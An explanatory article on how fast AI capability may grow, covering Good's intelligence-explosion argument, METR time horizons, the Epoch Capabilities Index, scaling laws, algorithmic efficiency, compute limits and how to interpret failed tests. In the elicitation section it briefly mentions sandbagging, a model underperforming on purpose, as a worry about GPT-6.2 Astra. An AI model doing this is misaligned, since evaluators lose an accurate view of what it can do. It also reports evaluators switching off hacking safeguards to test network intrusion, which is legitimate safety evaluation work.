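# AI takeoff speed: what compute, self-improvement and past failures say about how fast AI capability will grow

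## What is takeoff speed, and how is AI capability measured?

AI takeoff speed is how quickly, in calendar time, AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Some forecasters expect this to take months, others decades, and some doubt it will ever begin. The speed matters because it determines how much time companies, governments and everyone else would have to notice a problem and respond.

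Any view of takeoff speed has to account for how often AI has fallen short of forecasts. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build a machine far cleverer than any human within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, an online catalogue of such forecasts, lists that one as incorrect. AI has progressed a great deal since then. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They judge that the productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold for an intelligence explosion, which they define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A sceptic can read this record as evidence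 about the next twenty years, while someone who expects a fast takeoff can answer that a process with a threshold looks uneventful until it reaches the threshold.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

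Good's premises establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how long each step takes or how large the improvement is. Suppose a machine needs twelve months to design a successor that is 10% faster at design work. If the next 10% takes 5% more work than the last, the successor finishes in about 11.5 months, and each later generation arrives sooner. If the next 10% takes 20% more work, the successor needs about 13.1 months, and each later generation takes longer. If the improvements instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but none ever becomes 22% faster than the first. All three cases satisfy Good's premises, but only the first, in which the intervals shrink, looks like an explosion.

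In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from Good's paragraph and identifies the missing quantity as the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", roughly how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He treats it as an open problem.

### From better AI to faster research

AI progress has four main inputs. Compute is computing power, which developers use to create models (training compute), to run them (inference compute) and to test research ideas (experimental compute). Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability. Data is what models learn from, and research labour is the work of devising and testing improvements.

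AI systems now supply some of that labour, so improvements in AI feed back into AI development. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the term has several meanings. Some writers apply it to any such feedback, according to a research note from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises, or for AI development that needs no people at all. In the broad sense, which covers both a system that edits itself and one that helps build its successor, recursive self-improvement is already routine. The METR researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes and instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers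 or computing hardware.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into links:

better AI → more research labour → more total research effort → better AI

Each arrow can be strong or weak. A more capable model does more of the research, faster and in many copies at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Extra labour adds to total research effort only to the extent that there is enough compute to test the extra ideas. That effort then has to produce better AI, which gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Progress accelerates only if the arrows together are strong enough to more than offset this growing difficulty.

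Loops like this are common in technology. Engineers, for example, have long designed new chips with tools that run on earlier ones. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be different because AI could come to supply nearly all the labour in the loop. They also separate hardware advances from software advances because the two take effect at different speeds. A company can put an improved model back to work on research almost immediately, whereas a better chip usually takes years to arrive because it depends on factories and construction.

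### When it starts, how long it lasts, and when the economy changes

Arguments about takeoff often conflate when it begins, how long it takes and when it affects the wider economy. These can vary separately. For example, a takeoff that began in 2028 and lasted fifteen years would be early but slow.

Evidence can also change estimates of when takeoff will start much more than estimates of its speed. Davidson gives an example in a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment moved Davidson strongly towards thinking that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A shortage of compute for experiments could still hold research back after full automation.

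Economic effects may lag further. Chan and colleagues note that even AI better than people in every area might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and developers must comply with regulation. Flat productivity statistics are therefore weak evidence about what is happening inside an AI company.

### Time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes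 nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timings.

AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

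Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of attempts at twelve-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at five-hour tasks.

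From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at four minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) at about three hours. In November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

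People misread the time horizon in several ways. It measures how difficult tasks are for humans, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It is also an average over very uneven abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes something more like research judgment, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

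The human times are also uncertain. On repairs to METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in human times throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), moving from 170 tasks to 228 cut the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, for a largely overlapping set of models. Estimates are especially uncertain when a model can do nearly every task in the suite. Lee reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on the older tasks.

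### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other main yardstick draws on many tests at once. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a good one lasts only a few years before the best models score near the maximum. The research group Epoch AI gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

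expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores. It can do this because some models have taken more than one benchmark. If several models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, Epoch can use their results to estimate how much harder the new one is, and then place models that took only one of them on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, the paper behind the index, presents detecting sudden accelerations in capability as one use of the method.

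The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. An equal number of points is meant to represent an equal improvement anywhere on the scale. This depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and a different curve would space the models somewhat differently.

### Why "accelerating" needs a stated measure

Chess ratings show how much the choice of scale can do. Under the Elo system a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Take a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year:

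| Year | Rating lead | Odds against the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The chess program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds grow exponentially and its score flattens out, even though all three measure the same play.

The two AI measures are related in much the same way. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year is a straight line on the ECI chart, but the time horizon grows eightfold each year. It is therefore accurate to say that yearly gains keep growing when measured in hours and that they stay constant when measured in ECI points.

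Even equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal advances. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

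A claim that AI is accelerating should specify the unit of measurement. METR's assessment of Anthropic found capability improving about twice as fast as before, a comparison that Mowshowitz (2026) gives in ECI points in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the earlier relationship between ECI points and time horizons still held, time horizons would be doubling in half the time they took before.

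### How much a failure should change a forecast

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, and multiplying the earlier odds by it gives the new odds. Suppose someone has left their phone either at home or at the office, with equal probability. They ring it while at home and hear nothing. If the phone is at the office, silence is certain. If it is at home and they keep the ringer on nine days in ten, silence has a probability of only 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of the office and the odds go from 1:1 to 10:1. But if they keep the ringer off four days in five, silence has a probability of 80% when the phone is at home. The ratio is then 1.25, and the probability that the phone is at the office rises only from 50% to about 56%. Similarly, someone who expects a fast AI takeoff in the 2040s and someone who expects none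 at all both thought it nearly certain that 2026 would pass without one, so its absence does almost nothing to settle their disagreement. The lack of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century is stronger evidence against Good's forecast, which gave that outcome less than even odds. It favours a forecast of "not before 2000" over Good's by more than 2 to 1.

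## How much more capable does an AI system become when it gets more computing power?

More computing power makes language models better in a regular way, but with steeply diminishing returns. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Much of AI's recent progress has come as training runs have grown, so a forecaster needs to know how much progress would continue if they stopped growing.

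### Loss and the first scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. Researchers average this over a large body of text. The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so

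C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, so multiplying any one of them by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by another fixed factor, as long as the other two were not in short supply. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train a bigger model. With ten times the compute, they calculated, a developer should use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text.

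GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

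The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. A training run normally takes smaller and smaller steps towards its end. Kaplan and colleagues planned this slowdown for one fixed length of run, which made training on less data look worse than it needed to. Most of their models were also very small, and their parameter counts left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model.

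### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula for the loss L:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is irreducible because no model can predict with certainty which of several sensible words a writer chose. The other two terms are the reducible part of the loss. The second is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data.

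A developer with ten times the compute gets the lowest loss by increasing N and D so that both penalties shrink by the same factor. This takes about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. Both 2.8^−0.34 and 3.5^−0.28 are about 0.70, so the reducible loss falls by about 30%. In general, the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power of −(0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.154.

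| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | 100% |
| ×10 | ×2.8 | ×3.5 | 70% |
| ×100 | ×8 | ×12.5 | 49% |
| ×1,000 | ×23 | ×44 | 35% |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, and halving it again takes another 90 times.

Those exponents turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which imply that ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. The published formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula implies about 20, which is the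 ratio Chinchilla used. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the models' parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

The exponents also vary with the text and how it is split into tokens. In their own experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a compute exponent of 0.093 rather than 0.154. With an exponent of 0.093, tenfold compute removes only 19% of the reducible loss.

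Developers have moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio for a different reason. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model half the size needs half as much compute per token. Developers therefore train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

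### From lower loss to better performance

Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla's total loss is about 1.97, and ten times the compute would lower it to 1.92. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens, and 1.92 to a choice among 6.8. This small change in the average can hide a large change on the few tokens that depend on, say, getting a calculation right, because the average also covers many tokens that any decent model predicts and many that no model could.

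Tasks also involve many steps. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds on 5% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds on 37%, and at 99.9% on 90%. The success rate can therefore rise quickly while the loss falls steadily, and when it rises depends on the task. Further training after the first stage can also make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

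Broad measures of capability rise more regularly with compute than performance on individual tasks does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to put the gain at about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. Ten times the compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold. This pattern held across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though the gains were somewhat smaller among the largest models.

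These two results are hard to reconcile. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 index points, a 15-point gain should increase it eightfold. Whitfill and colleagues had only two families and estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The effect of each tenfold increase in compute on time horizons is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly three.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

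Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and at run time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. At run time, the model can write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early models of this kind.

Training a model takes a large amount of computation once, while running it takes a much smaller amount for each answer. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations. A model of that size would use about 1.4 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so about 400 million such answers would take as much computation as the training run. A company can easily use a thousand times more reasoning on one important problem, but not on every question from every user. Longer reasoning also uses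 chips that could run more copies of the model.

Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated in 2025 that moving from conventional to reasoning models raised capability as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute (compute for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), but with much higher running costs. If a tenfold increase adds 15 index points, that gain equals about one year of progress at the current pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts that pace at 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived.

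Training and run-time compute can partly replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more index point has the same effect as 16% to 35% more compute for running AI researchers. Ten times the training compute would then be equivalent to roughly 9 to 90 times the run-time compute. They warn that the estimate is out of date because it draws on work from 2023, before reasoning models. It also combines two studies that used different tasks.

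The compute needed to run a model at a given level of ability falls fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a measurement based on the prices of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. At that rate, an answer that takes a lot of compute this year may take about a tenth as much in two years.

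Nobody outside the AI companies can calculate what the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would bring. Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished and that data on the training compute of models since 2024 are scarce. Reinforcement learning also works best where results can be checked quickly. Chan and colleagues say models have learned from their own attempts in mathematics and coding, but biology may have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

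### How much progress comes from algorithms?

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If A doubles, the same hardware can do what previously took twice as much. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by A.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast algorithms improve. It analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Tadepalli reports the 95% interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the whole period, this made training about 22,000 times as efficient, while physical compute grew about ten-million-fold. That is 4.3 factors of ten from algorithms and 7 from physical compute, so algorithms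 account for nearly two-fifths of the growth in effective compute, measured in factors of ten.

Estimates that also cover later stages of training are higher and less certain. Whitfill and colleagues divided the growth in time horizons by the effect of compute on them to get the growth in effective compute, then took out the growth in physical compute. This left a 3.5-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate by Ho of 10-fold a year.

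Epoch AI says that most of the measured "algorithmic" progress could be due to better training data rather than better algorithms. It also warns that relaxing some assumptions changes certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small version of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from the older LSTM design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the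 total stayed below 100.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained models of several sizes. To reach a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
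| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes become more valuable as compute grows, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The same inventions might reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 20 in a training run of 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 scale. The total is extrapolated a long way from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters, so a small error in either trend would change it a great deal. It also differs from the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

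If the finding is right, some of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of discoveries came from a few discoveries that improved efficiency more as computing budgets rose. The changes that help equally at every scale improved efficiency by only about 9% a year. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured gain also depends on the baseline. The same sequence of ever larger models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs and nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

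Progress would not necessarily drop to 9% a year if compute stopped growing. A company that found something as good as the transformer would still get the full benefit at its existing scale, and would miss only the further benefit from larger training runs. Finding such an improvement could be harder than benefiting from it, because tests that use little compute may not reveal its value. Large developers also gain more from these improvements than small ones do, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses.

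### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

Compute and algorithms have both improved year after year, so we can't tell from the record of leading models how much each contributed. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and capability rises by 14 index points a year, both close to current rates. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, then compute accounts for 10.5 of the 14, and algorithmic efficiency must grow 1.7-fold a year to account for the rest. If a tenfold increase adds only 10 points, compute accounts for 7, and algorithmic efficiency must grow fivefold a year.

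Researchers can learn more by comparing models that differ in compute but not in method, as Whitfill and colleagues did, or by retraining old designs with modern compute budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues did on a small scale. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency could reduce Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of about ten.

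Compute also helps researchers find better algorithms, so even a perfect split of past progress between compute and algorithms would not show what happens when compute growth slows. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments that need compute. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If all compute for research and training grows half as fast, measured in doublings per year, so does the time horizon. When the model also includes human researchers and hiring continues, halving compute growth reduces growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%.

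OpenAI's own spending projections have compute growth slowing from about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend simply continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models would make both delays longer.

The dates are already doubtful, because time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling used to calculate the dates. This faster growth is also some evidence against the model. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute has stayed near fivefold a year, so if time horizons strictly tracked training compute, their growth would not have sped up. Total research compute may have grown faster, however. The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, so it rules out by assumption any acceleration driven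 by AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips.

### How long can training compute keep growing?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. The largest training run on Epoch's public list in mid-2026 was Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 850 times as many as Chinchilla.

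Part of this growth came from longer training runs, which cannot keep lengthening for many more years. Leading runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of all scaling since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can still finish ahead. On current trends, the leading runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, fivefold growth would become about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

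The supply of chips sets a further limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies can outpace this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI thinks others still hold most AI compute. But a company that doubles its share every year goes from 5% to 80% in four years. After that, its compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Speeding up chip production further would require dramatic changes in the economy, because investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Text is also running short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

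If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would double about every nine months instead of every five. At 15 index points per tenfold increase, compute would directly add 6 points a year instead of 10.5. If time horizons grew strictly in step with compute, they would double about every seven months instead of every four. Kwa and colleagues expect a smaller effect, because companies short of compute would invest more in algorithms.

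## If an AI system fails at a task today, what does that say about later systems?

Many arguments against a fast takeoff start from what AI systems can't do. Someone who reports that an AI system failed at a task may mean that this system can't do it, that systems of this kind can't do it, or that no later system will. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, and a failed test often doesn't even show that the tested system lacks the ability.

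### What a run of failures rules out

If a model fails a task 20 times in a row, the test rules out only success rates above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that succeeds on 14% of attempts would still fail all 20 in about one test in 20, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row rule out success rates above 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

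A success rate of 1% is nearly useless to someone who gets one attempt, but over 500 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. The extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A programmer can run 500 candidate programs through automatic tests and keep one that passes, but a manager has no such test for 500 business plans.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. METR found that GPT-5 always failed some tasks and always succeeded at others of similar length. A model that misreads an instruction will probably misread it again, so a tester may learn little more from 20 attempts at a task than from one. If all 20 fail for that reason, rewording the instruction could make the model succeed every time.

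### What testers miss

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, more attempts or light extra training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much this improves performance, measured as compute-equivalent gain. If a model with training compute C performs as well with a technique as a model with training compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

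| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | ×10 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | ×200 |
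| Training on examples of people following instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Toolformer, the tool-using model in the top row, had 6.7 billion parameters but beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Most of the techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a tester who left out one of these techniques could underrate a model by the equivalent of a year or more of that growth.

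Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers also tend to publish techniques that work, which probably makes the typical gain look larger than it is. Most of the gains were limited to certain kinds of task, as with a calculator, which helps a model do arithmetic but doesn't improve its essays.

Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models, which now routinely reason step by step and use tools. Testers can still miss much of what a model can do. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released in March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*), puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two versions of the harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. In the standard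 version, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other version uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness at low effort, but could score 98% with a better set-up, which also cost less (about $21,000, against $38,000 for the low-effort runs). A score from the standard harness is therefore a poor guide to the most that Astra can do. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep that harness, because it lets them compare models from different companies on equal terms.

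Most of the progress on this benchmark did not come from better elicitation. When ARC Prize launched it, the best of the leading systems it tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, R&D World reports. About six months later, Astra scored 62.7% even in the standard harness.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among the worries about GPT-6.2 Astra.

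### From one system to a kind of system

A sceptic who argues that similar systems will fail because one system did needs an explanation of the failure that applies to all of them. Sometimes there is a mathematical one. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, a 2024 paper on an information-retrieval problem, finds that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve the problem at a given difficulty. Prompting cannot overcome this limit, but it applies only to transformers with too few layers, and developers can add more.

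Explanations without a proof behind them have a worse record. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design, which reads text in one direction only, or its training to predict the next word. They proposed building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinchilla also failed, with somewhat more training compute than GPT-3. PaLM, a Google model of the same basic design with about eight times GPT-3's training compute, then scored clearly above chance.

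ARC Prize made a similar forecast about ARC-AGI-3. It expected that even an AI system that could finish the games might need far more exploratory moves than a person, and that this difference would continue to distinguish AI from people. In its maximum-effort run with OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

### Why success can arrive suddenly

On the 100-step task described earlier, which one mistake ruins, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time looks hopeless even after 20 attempts:

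| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Chance of any success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.05% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 97% | 5% | 62% |
| 99% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step of a long task from 90% to 95% halves its mistakes, but a tester who makes 20 attempts and counts only finished tasks will usually see no change. The next few percentage points take the model from almost always failing to often succeeding. A tester who scored each step would have seen steady progress.

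In real tasks a model can often correct its own mistakes, which can make the change from failure to success more abrupt. If a model that gets 90% of steps right learns to correct nine in ten of its errors, it effectively gets 99% right. Its success rate on a task with 100 steps, all of which must be right, then rises from 0.003% to 37%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently recorded a jump of about this size. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The models had to find a way in by themselves, and AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available by August 2026, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Its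 successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). These pass-or-fail results alone don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol got nowhere or got most of the way.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed about five times as much compute. Wei and colleagues concluded that researchers could not have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

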